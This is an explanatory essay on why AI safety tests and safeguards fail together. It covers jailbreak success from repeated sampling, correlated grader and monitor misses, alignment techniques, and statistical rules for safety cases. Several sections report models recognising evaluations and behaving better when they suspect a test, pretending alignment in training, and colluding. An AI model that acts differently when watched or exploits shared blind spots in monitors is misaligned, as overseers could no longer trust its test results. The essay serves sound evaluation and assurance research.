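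They also tried an attack with no cleverness in it. They sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2, 50 times each without disguising them, using a setting that makes the answers more random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. (The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

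Some of those 160 requests were not harmful either, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Grading errors also distort results. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and a grader grades about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the grader tends to miss harmful answers from the first model and wrongly flag harmless ones from the second, the measured rates can be 46% and 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the first model was safer.

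### Requests built from the same template

All the calculations for fixed benchmarks assume that the requests are independent. But benchmarks are often built from a few templates with varied wording or topics, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. This dependence alone makes a test weaker evidence. Different tests can also share a weakness, which the next section covers.

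Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect. The average of *n* independent results has a variance of σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single result. If the results come in groups of *m*, and any two in the same group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing *n* by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent results. Suppose 520 requests come from 52 templates with ten versions each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 520 requests give about as much information as 95 independent ones. If there are no failures, the rule of three then puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3.2%, instead of about 0.6% for 520 independent requests.

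Writing more versions of each template barely helps. With 100 versions of each, the benchmark would have 5,200 requests but give about as much information as 103 independent ones. To learn much more, the testers need new templates.

Kaur warns that the design effect is only an approximation here, because it describes the spread of an average rather than the chance of a clean run. Kaur prefers the beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate. With the same correlation, and harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of about 0.47 under that model. Roughly 150 independent requests would give the same ratio, so in this case the design effect understates the evidence. Under either method, most of the apparent evidence is lost, since 520 independent requests would have given a ratio of 0.073.

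Developers seldom publish the data needed for this correction. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, a 2023 model that gave a harmful response to four of 328 test requests. Anthropic sampled five responses to each request, or 1,640 in all, but reported only how many requests produced at least one harmful response. Users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate the harm rate per response from the published figures.

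### When a model fails a capability test

A model's failure on a capability evaluation is reassuring, but it may only reflect weak elicitation, where the testers did not bring out the model's best performance. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI abilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up if it does not describe the elicitation.

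The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured part of this gap by varying how many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, a model could use on each task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the results for hacking tasks as a time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. An assessor who used the smaller budget would have concluded that a model could not carry out a six-hour attack, when it usually could with the larger one.

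The gap varies by benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's article, reports tests in which models had larger budgets than testers typically use and could submit answers repeatedly. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on both FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. They rose by 1.3 points or less on two software engineering benchmarks, where the usual budgets are already large, and hardly changed on HealthBench, which tests medical advice.

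An assessor can allow for weak elicitation by adding it to the miss rate. Suppose that a well-run test misses 10% of capable models and that incapable models always fail. If there is a 30% chance that the elicitation was too weak for any model to pass, a capable model fails with probability

30% + (70% × 10%) = 37%

The likelihood ratio of a failure is therefore 0.37 instead of 0.1. A failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 27%, rather than to 9%. Adding more tasks with the same weak set-up cannot bring the ratio below 0.3, because a capable model would fail them all.

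Nobody has a reliable way to arrive at that 30%, but the assessor can check whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out. On AISI's set of short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000. A failure on the hacking tasks therefore needs a larger discount. Even a levelled-off score does not prove inability, since McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and better tools might have raised the scores. They also found that newer models usually reach higher scores with large budgets, so a discount based on last year's models may be too small.

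Testers could always try harder, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there is no clear point at which they have done enough. It uses the effort a motivated bad actor would make as the standard. For the criminal gang in the hospital example, this means a budget the gang could afford. AISI points out that the cost per token is falling, so an ability that only a well-funded attacker could draw out this year may be affordable for the gang next year, even if the model has not changed.

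## Why tests and safeguards fail together

Weak elicitation can make a capable model fail every task in an evaluation. Similarly, a common cause such as evaluation awareness can let an unsafe model pass every test in a programme.

Let *c* be the probability that an unsafe model benefits from such a cause. If it does not, assume that the tests miss it independently, with miss rates m₁, m₂ and so on. Then

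P(all pass | unsafe) = c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

The first term covers models that pass every test because of the common cause, and the second covers models that pass them all by chance.

Suppose an assessor runs five tests that each miss 20% of unsafe models. If the tests fail independently, all five miss an unsafe model 0.03% of the time, or about once in 3,100. If there is also a 5% chance (*c*) that a shared cause makes every test miss the model, all five miss it 5.03% of the time, or about once in 20.

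| Number of tests | All miss, if c = 0 | All miss, if c = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

As the assessor adds tests, the second term shrinks towards zero but the first does not change, so the figure never falls below *c*. If 100 of 1,000 models are unsafe, about five of the unsafe models and all 900 safe ones pass every test, so a model that has passed has a 0.6% chance of being unsafe. If the tests failed independently, that chance would be 0.004%.

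The top row of the table shows why an assessor can easily overlook this. The common cause raises each test's miss rate to 24%, which is the rate she would find by studying the tests one at a time. She would then multiply the five rates and estimate a 0.08% chance that all five tests miss, which is 63 times too low.

The 5% is invented, but the probability could be about that high even if each possible cause were unlikely. If there were five unrelated causes, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one occurring would be 4.9%.

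The floor holds only if the cause defeats every test completely. If the cause raises each miss rate to 80% instead of 100%, the chance that all five tests miss is 1.7%, and with ten tests it is 0.5%. Adding a test that the cause does not affect is far more useful. Even if the cause defeats the original five completely, one such test with the same 20% miss rate cuts the chance that every test misses from 5% to 1%.

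The formula also applies to safeguards, with harmful requests taking the place of unsafe models. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the filters are independent, 1,000 harmful requests in a million get past all three. But if 2% of the requests have some feature that defeats every filter, about 21,000 get through.

### Where common causes come from

Weak elicitation can make many capability evaluations fail together, because testers often run them with the same tools, prompts and budget. Evaluation awareness can affect every test of a model's behaviour, and the research measuring it is discussed below. Three other causes have more to do with the testers than with the model.

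One reason tests and safeguards fail together is shared data. A model that has learned to refuse the kind of request found in AdvBench may also do well on HarmBench, which Kaur found to be similar, even if it would answer harmful requests that look different. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) makes a similar argument about software security, where AI models now write code, defend it and look for flaws in it. Ghanem cites an analysis of 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same errors. Using another company's model to check the code may not help much if both companies trained their models on the same public code.

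The same AI grader may also score every test in the programme, so harmful behaviour it fails to recognise will go unnoticed in all of them. The problem is worse if the grader is the model under test or a closely related model. Ghanem cites experiments in which AI graders recognised their own writing and scored it more favourably than people did.

Ghanem proposes measuring this by comparing how often a checker misses a model's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. If a checker misses 30% of the model's own flaws but only 10% of the planted ones (invented figures), the ratio is 3, and the 10% miss rate doesn't show how well the checker works on that model.

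The hardest cause to deal with is a threat that nobody considered. Testers choose their tests, and engineers design their safeguards, from the same list of threats. If the list leaves out a way of causing harm, more testing from that list will not reveal it. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a nuclear engineering example in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a reactor protection program from written requirements. When the researchers compared the programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. In AI testing, the threat model corresponds to those requirements. Test results can't be used to estimate how likely the threat model is to have a gap, so an assessor has to judge that part of *c* by other means.

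### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. It reports each model's AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. A 2025 study of nine models found scores of up to 83% overall and 95% on transcripts of models working as agents.

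The best model in the 2026 study was Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, so current models may well do better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* also suggests this, because it found that the ability rose steadily with model size across 15 models.

These scores depend on the method. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked badly on another, lowering the score by up to eight percentage points. The scores also varied with which model had written the real-use transcripts. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound, because a model that cannot spot a test when asked directly is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

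Other researchers count how often a model mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in up to a third of the runs in one set of tests for scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they cite a rise from 20% to 80% during training. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* puts the same model's rate at only 10% to 15% in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. A model probably has no single rate, because some tests are much easier to recognise as tests than others.

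A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of mentions does not show that it is unaware. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to tell, better than chance, whether a prompt came from a test or real use. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

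Anthropic has already discarded some results for this reason. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes using many similar variants of three scenarios to test whether the model would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. The model often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the scenarios when it did not write this. Anthropic withheld the full results because it did not trust them to represent real situations. The model's recognition of the tests could have affected every variant, however many Anthropic had written.

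According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an outside evaluator declined to assess whether another advanced model was misaligned, because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results were unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise every test without distorting the results, as long as it behaves the same way regardless. The evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

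Some of the strongest evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, it was sometimes more likely to take misaligned actions. The speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a clear change in behaviour when researchers removed a model's visible reasoning about tests. Bharadwaj summarises work by the AI company Goodfire and AISI, which found that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

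Other studies have found little effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers inserted or deleted remarks about being tested in models' reasoning, and the models' answers hardly changed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models. Only five of them complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they judged that someone was observing them.

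The experiment with inserted and deleted remarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may still recognise a test after researchers delete the sentence in which it said so. Altering the model's internal activity is a more direct method. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2026) checked this method on a model they had trained to write Python code in a particular style during tests. When they suppressed its awareness of tests, it wrote code as it would in ordinary use. Because they had created the difference in behaviour themselves, this does not show how common such differences are.

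Awareness of being tested can also cause false alarms by making a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has noticed that its actions have no consequences.

None of these studies measures *c*. To measure it, researchers would need to know how often a model that is unsafe in ordinary use recognises the tests and therefore behaves well in all of them. Suppose 90% of unsafe models can recognise all the tests, and 5% of those behave well in all of them because of it. Then *c* is 4.5%. The first number is easier to measure, and published scores suggest it is already high for many tests. The second is very uncertain, and *c* is proportional to it. It seems reasonable to treat evaluation awareness as a serious candidate for a common cause without assuming that it defeats most tests today.

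### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers ran into the same problem decades ago. They had hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking the majority answer. If each version fails independently, two will rarely be wrong at once.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared their results with those from a program they trusted.

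Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases.

One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. If the failures had been unrelated, the chance of even one shared failure in a million cases would have been only about 1%.

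The same mistake can cause different failures. Four students wrongly assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail in only eight cases.

Critics objected that the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson replied that the most experienced professional in the group had also made several of the shared mistakes. Bishop points out that the launch program combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition often affects the answer only when all the others are false. Unrelated errors in two programs can therefore cause failures on the same cases. Bishop thinks this could multiply coincident failures by ten or a hundred, which would make the launch problem close to a worst case. Knight and Leveson were careful not to generalise to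 other programs. Their result is good evidence against assuming independence, but it does not justify applying the factor of ten to AI tests.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Nobody in that experiment copied from anyone else, and the programs shared no code. Two other researchers, Eckhardt and Lee, had already proposed an explanation for such overlaps, which is that some cases are harder than others for everyone. Ghanem gives the formula for two checks:

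P(both miss) = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

The covariance is positive if the cases that A tends to miss are also the ones that B tends to miss.

Suppose half of all unsafe models are easy to catch and half are hard. Two tests each miss 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, so each misses 20% overall. If the tests are independent within each half, then 0.25% of the easy models and 12.25% of the hard ones get past both tests, or 6.25% overall. An assessor who multiplied the two averages would get 4%. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of the companies with aggressive managers.

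Five such tests would all miss an unsafe model 0.26% of the time, which is eight times the product but still far below 5%. Differences in difficulty therefore raise the joint miss rate less than a common cause that defeats every test, and each further test still lowers it. This does not hold when some cases are so hard that no available test can catch them, and in practice those cases determine *c*.

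The covariance can also be negative. If test B misses 35% of the models that are easy for A and 5% of those that are hard for A, both tests still miss 20% on average. But they both miss the same model only 1.75% of the time, compared with 4% if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller, who extended the theory, argued that engineers could aim for this by using different methods. Bishop reports that it sometimes happens by accident. In a follow-up to the reactor project, some pairs of faults never caused a failure together, because one program's error always produced a 1 and the other's always produced a 0.

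### Shared errors across language models

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment at much lower cost by having AI coding agents write programs for the original launch problem. The study used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. On a million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with a predicted 115.

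Most of the failures came from two similar conditions in the specification. Many programs computed the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle. Programs in all three languages, written by several companies' agents, contained this mistake. Bishop's objection about hidden errors is weaker here because Ron and colleagues could trace the overlapping failures to a mistake the programs shared.

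Ghanem also cites a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models solved 224 programming problems in five languages. After discarding programs that failed basic checks, the researchers found that 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict. The figure rose to 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is bad for safety testing, which often focuses on unusual inputs.

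Programs from the same model overlapped the most. Changing the programming language reduced the overlap a little, but rewording the request made almost no difference, even when the request included an instruction to be unconventional. An assessor who runs the same AI grader three times with different instructions should therefore not expect three independent judgments.

Nogueira and colleagues' prediction assumes that every input is equally likely to cause a failure, so part of the overlap they found must come from some inputs being harder than others. The cause of the overlap doesn't affect estimates of the joint miss rate, but it matters for deciding what to do about the overlap. Using a different model would reduce the overlap that comes from shared tendencies, but that model might fail just as often on the hard inputs.

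Researchers disagree about whether better models will make more varied errors. Goel and colleagues, cited by Ghanem, compared many pairs of models and found that their mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had less in common with other models, but they tested only 12 models on one kind of task, and those models were well behind the best of 2026. Neither study settles the question for current models.

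### Three measures of overlap

AI systems that check for safety problems also tend to miss the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found that two AI reviewers each missed 10.5% of cases. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of cases together, but they missed 5.2%. The joint miss rate for a rule-based reviewer and an AI reviewer was close to the rate expected under independence. The figures for the two AI reviewers are enough to calculate three common measures of overlap.

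The simplest is the ratio to the product, which divides the observed rate by the predicted one:

5.2% / (10.5% × 10.5%) = 4.7

A ratio of 1 means that the misses are independent. The correlation coefficient instead compares the excess over the prediction with the largest excess possible when both miss rates are 10.5%:

(5.2% − 1.1%) / (10.5% − 1.1%) = 0.43

This is 0 for independent misses and 1 if the two reviewers miss exactly the same cases.

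The beta factor, a measure from reliability engineering, is the share of one component's failures that come from a common cause. It equals *c* divided by the component's total miss rate. An assessor finds *c* by fitting the formula at the start of this section to the observed figures. Here *c* is about 4.8%, and each reviewer misses about 6% of the remaining cases. Dividing 4.8% by the total miss rate of 10.5% gives a beta factor of 0.46.

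| Measure | Two AI reviewers | If independent | If they miss the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio to the product | 4.7 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Correlation coefficient | 0.43 | 0 | 1 |
| Beta factor | 0.46 | 0 | 1 |

The ratio is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because its maximum depends on the miss rates. Two reviewers that each missed 1% of cases could have a ratio of up to 100. Comparisons can be misleading, as in Ron and colleagues' results, where two or more programs failed together on 419 cases in each of the three languages. The ratio was 17 for Python and 155 for Pascal only because the predicted numbers were different.

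The correlation coefficient has a different flaw. It can look moderate even when a second test adds nothing to the first. If one test misses 10% of cases and another misses 50%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.33, even if the second test misses everything that the first one misses.

The beta factor is probably the most useful of the three for planning, because it can be used to predict how much another reviewer would help. If a third AI reviewer had the same miss rate and the same common cause, all three would miss 4.9% of cases, hardly better than the 5.2% for two. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 0.1%. The prediction assumes that all the overlap comes from a cause that makes every reviewer miss. If some of it comes from cases that are merely hard, a third reviewer would help more than this.

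All three measures require cases in which somebody already knows the right answer. That is feasible for reviewers, which can judge hundreds of cases, but much harder for tests of whole models. To confirm that five tests all miss the same unsafe model no more than 0.03% of the time, the rule of three would require more than 9,000 models known to be unsafe, none of which passed all five tests. Butler and Finelli similarly argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very low failure rates life-critical systems need, no feasible experiment could justify the assumption that separately written versions of software fail independently.

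### Alignment techniques that share failure conditions

A developer may also rely on several methods of training a model to behave well, hoping that at least one works. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far these methods would fail under the same conditions.

They consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- developers are unwilling to pay the technique's cost in money or performance
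- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly
- models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- AI systems collude with each other
- narrow training on something harmful, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- a model carries the wrong lessons from its training into new situations

Their table rates seven techniques against these conditions.

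| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI rates them, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person judges | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts inside the model | 2 | 0 |
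| Scientist AI | A proposed system that explains things but has no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, then trains on the results | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques take the fewest resources to use, and they share five failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They are more hopeful about combining debate with representation engineering, because only one condition, the AI learning the wrong lessons from training, would clearly make both fail.

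Suppose that each condition has a 5% chance of occurring, independently of the others, and always defeats the techniques exposed to it. The first three techniques then have a 23% chance of all failing together, because any one of their five shared conditions defeats all three. Setting aside the unclear rating for debate's cost, debate and representation engineering have only a 6% chance of both failing, so two techniques with different weaknesses would be more reliable than three with the same ones.

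Those numbers depend on assumptions that go well beyond what Dung and Mai show. They count a condition against a technique if there is a "non-negligible chance" that the technique fails under it, which could mean 2% or 90%. Two techniques exposed to the same condition might also fail in different cases, as the programs with the cosine mistake mostly did. The conditions are probably not independent, since a sudden jump in ability, for instance, might make both pretence and collusion more likely.

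A technique can also get a clean rating for a problem it does nothing to prevent. Representation engineering has a clean rating for collusion because collusion doesn't affect how it works, but it doesn't stop two AIs from colluding in a debate. If they collude, the combination of debate and representation engineering is safe only if representation engineering is enough by itself.

Some of Dung and Mai's ratings are also inconsistent. In their table, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but in the text they warn that it may be prone to both, which would raise its count of ways to fail from two to four. For Scientist AI, they call the effect of extreme abilities unclear in the table, but in the text they count it as a way to fail. These inconsistencies matter because Dung and Mai consider these two techniques the most promising on paper. They describe the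 whole analysis as exploratory.

Their point about the first three techniques still holds despite these objections. All three adjust a model by rewarding or copying answers that a supervisor approves of, so a model that behaves well only to look good to the supervisor could defeat all of them. A developer who lists all three in a safety case should get only a little more credit than for listing one.

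Dung and Mai leave out evaluations and monitoring, but suggest these are promising additional layers because they work differently. That seems too optimistic about behavioural evaluations. A model that pretends to be aligned during training would have the same reason to pretend in a test, so the training and the test could fail together.

### What dependent layers still add

Extra layers still help even when their failures are correlated. If a common cause makes every test fail 5% of the time, using five tests instead of one still reduces the chance of missing an unsafe model from 24% to 5%. Yang's second AI reviewer was far from independent of the first, but adding it still halved the share of missed cases.

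The software experiments also show that redundancy can be worthwhile even when failures are dependent. Bishop reports that in a NASA experiment, taking a majority vote among three versions of a program reduced the average failure rate by a factor of four. In a later experiment with better programs and fewer shared faults, the factor was 13, or 58 when the voting system could also correct errors along the way. Dependence limited the gains in both experiments.

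Ron and colleagues found that voting among three AI-written programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This drop overstates the benefit for a typical program, because a single very bad program caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average before voting was about 173. Most of the trios that still failed did so close to 419 times, the maximum for any trio. Voting easily corrected for one bad program in a trio, but it could not help when two of the three programs made the same mistake about circles.

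Safety tests have an advantage over these voting systems because an assessor can hold a model back if any one test finds a problem, whereas a majority vote fails when two of three programs are wrong. Bishop makes the same comparison between voting systems and systems that shut down whenever two programs disagree. If each program has a 75% chance of being free of faults, a voting trio is protected 84% of the time and a pair that shuts down is protected 94% of the time. The drawback is more false alarms, which for an AI developer means delaying some safe models.

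The quality of individual programs or safeguards can also matter more than their variety. When Nogueira and colleagues combined five programs by majority vote, average reliability rose from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. Sets of five from a single model achieved only 24% of the gain expected from independence, but they were more reliable, at 94%. This is probably because the strongest models wrote more of the programs that passed the initial checks, and so supplied more of the single-model sets. A developer choosing a second safeguard may therefore do better with a good one that partly overlaps the first than with a poor one that is completely different.

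Running five tests is safer than running one, however much they overlap. The harm comes when a developer overstates the protection that the layers provide. A developer who believes that the tests miss one unsafe model in 3,100, when they miss one in 20, may release a more dangerous model or drop a safeguard that seems unnecessary. The resulting risk could be greater than if the developer had run a single test and known how weak it was.

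## Combining evidence without assuming independence

When an assessor can't assume that her tests fail independently, how she should combine their results depends on how the evidence supports the conclusion. In a chain, the conclusion depends on every claim being true, so the doubts about each claim add up. In corroboration, several pieces of evidence support the same claim, so the claim can still have support if one of them turns out to be worthless, and the doubts may shrink.

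*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example with three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence. If the conclusion needs all three, confidence in it could be as low as 55%. If each claim supports the conclusion by itself and the doubts about the claims are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 99.7%.

Most safety cases contain both chains and corroboration. For example, "The model cannot help with biological weapons, and it cannot help with cyberattacks" is a chain, while "Two red teams attacked the model and neither found anything" is corroboration. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, point out that readers of the usual safety case diagrams have to judge for themselves which of the two a set of arrows means.

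### When every claim must hold

The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If the claims are independent, the assessor can multiply the separate confidences. This is the product rule:

confidence in the conclusion = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

The other common rule is the sum of doubts, where the doubt in a claim is one minus the confidence in it. A chain fails if at least one of its claims is false. The probability of that cannot be more than the separate doubts added together, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. So

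confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Suppose an argument needs two claims to be true, and one is false in 10 of 100 imagined cases and the other in 15. If the two sets of cases don't overlap, 25 cases contain a false claim, so confidence that both claims are true is 75%. If the 10 all fall among the 15, it is 85%. The product rule, which assumes independence, gives 76.5%. Confidence in both claims can't exceed confidence in the less certain one, and it is highest when the claims tend to be false together. But when two tests support the same claim, they provide the least evidence if they tend to fail together.

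### A chain with a seven-day deadline

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies both rules to part of a safety case about cyber misuse. It uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby in which assessors check the logic of a safety case and look for reasons to doubt it before they assign any numbers.

The main claim was that if someone used the AI model for a new kind of cyberattack, the developer would detect this and take the model offline within seven days. It rested on three others: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five days of that, and the developer would take the model offline within one day of learning that it was no longer safe. Each of the three had a side-claim stating what must be true for its evidence to count, such as that a drill of the emergency procedure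 shows what the company would do in a real emergency. One more side-claim linked the three claims to the main one, for a total of seven components.

With illustrative inputs, including 60% confidence in the evidence for detection, the product rule gave a confidence of 0.2, while the sum of doubts gave 0 because the doubts added up to more than 100%. Barrett and colleagues then asked what confidence *p* an assessor would need in each component to be 95% sure of the conclusion. Under the product rule, *p*⁷ must equal 0.95, so *p* is 99.27%. Under the sum of doubts, seven equal doubts must add up to 5%, so *p* is 99.29%. The two rules nearly agree here because small independent doubts rarely coincide. Few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in how a company will respond to an attack nobody has seen, and these seven components are only a fragment of the whole safety case.

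Only the product rule assumes independence; the sum of doubts does not, although Barrett and colleagues write that both do. Their derivation treats independent doubts as adding up exactly, but doubts do so only when no two of the claims can be false at once. In every other case, the sum overstates the total doubt. The sum of doubts therefore gives a valid lower limit on confidence however the claims are linked, and an assessor who can defend her seven inputs can use it without studying the links.

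Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example. After allowing for the side-claims, the confidence in detection, updating and removal was 48%, 81% and 56%. They argue that the later claims already assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, so multiplying the three figures is exactly right and gives 21.8%. That is correct if whoever supplied the 81% was imagining a company that had just detected an attack within a day. Such a company is probably better run than average, and Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget and staff may serve all three steps. A company is also more likely to meet the seven-day deadline than to meet all three shorter ones, since staff who take two days to detect an attack could make up the time by updating the safety case in three days.

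Both rules seem to put thorough assessors at a disadvantage, because each extra condition they write down lowers the result. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use, partly because the top-level figure always comes out very low. In Herd and colleagues' example, belief in the top claim of a small argument is only 0.86 even with perfect evidence at the bottom, because they assign 5% uncertainty to each step of reasoning. The rules are only part of the reason for such low figures. If a conclusion really needs seven things to be true, anyone who is 95% sure of the conclusion should be even surer of each of the seven.

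For arguments that cover several hazards, Bloomfield and Rushby now prefer a weighted average. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and the confidence that the system can handle each is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is the chance that the system can handle whichever hazard turns up. Adding the doubts (10%, 5% and 20%) guarantees only a 65% chance that it can handle all of them. A widely used AI model will probably face every kind of misuse sooner or later, so the chance of handling all the hazards seems the better guide for a release decision.

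### Two tests of the same claim

When two pieces of evidence corroborate the same claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts instead of the confidences. In their example, testing makes an assessor 95% sure that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis, which inspects the code without running it, makes her 90% sure. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so if they are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5%.

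They then multiply the resulting 99.5% by her confidence that the two methods are different enough. If that is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% she had from testing alone. This is too low, because testing still supports 95% confidence even if the second method only repeats it. Including that case gives 90% × 99.5% plus 10% × 95%, or about 99%.

Multiplying the probabilities that a model is unsafe after each test can also count the prior twice. In the worked example at the start, a model that had passed one test had a 1.1% chance of being unsafe. Multiplying 1.1% by 1.1% gives 0.012%, but the correct probability after passing two independent tests was 0.11%. An assessor should combine the tests' miss rates first, then apply the prior once.

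The rest of this comparison uses one invented example, in which 2,000 of 10,000 models are unsafe. A red team's attack misses 20% of the unsafe models, and a review of each model's past conversations misses 10%. Neither test flags a safe model, and the model being judged has passed both. If the misses are independent, 2% of the unsafe models, or 40, pass both tests. All 8,000 safe models also pass, so the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 20% to 40 out of 8,040, or about 0.5%.

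### The best and worst cases

The two miss rates alone set limits on how often both tests can miss:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

The attack misses 400 unsafe models and the review misses 200. At worst, the 200 are all among the 400, so 200 unsafe models pass both tests. At best, the two groups don't overlap, so no unsafe model passes both. The joint miss rate is therefore between 0% and 10%, and the probability that a model that passes both is unsafe is between 0% and 2.4%. The limits on the joint miss rate are called Fréchet bounds.

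In the worst case, a set of tests catches no more than its best test would alone, however many there are. Lowering the review's miss rate from 10% to 5% would therefore halve the upper limit on how often both tests miss, while lowering the attack's from 20% to 11% would not change it.

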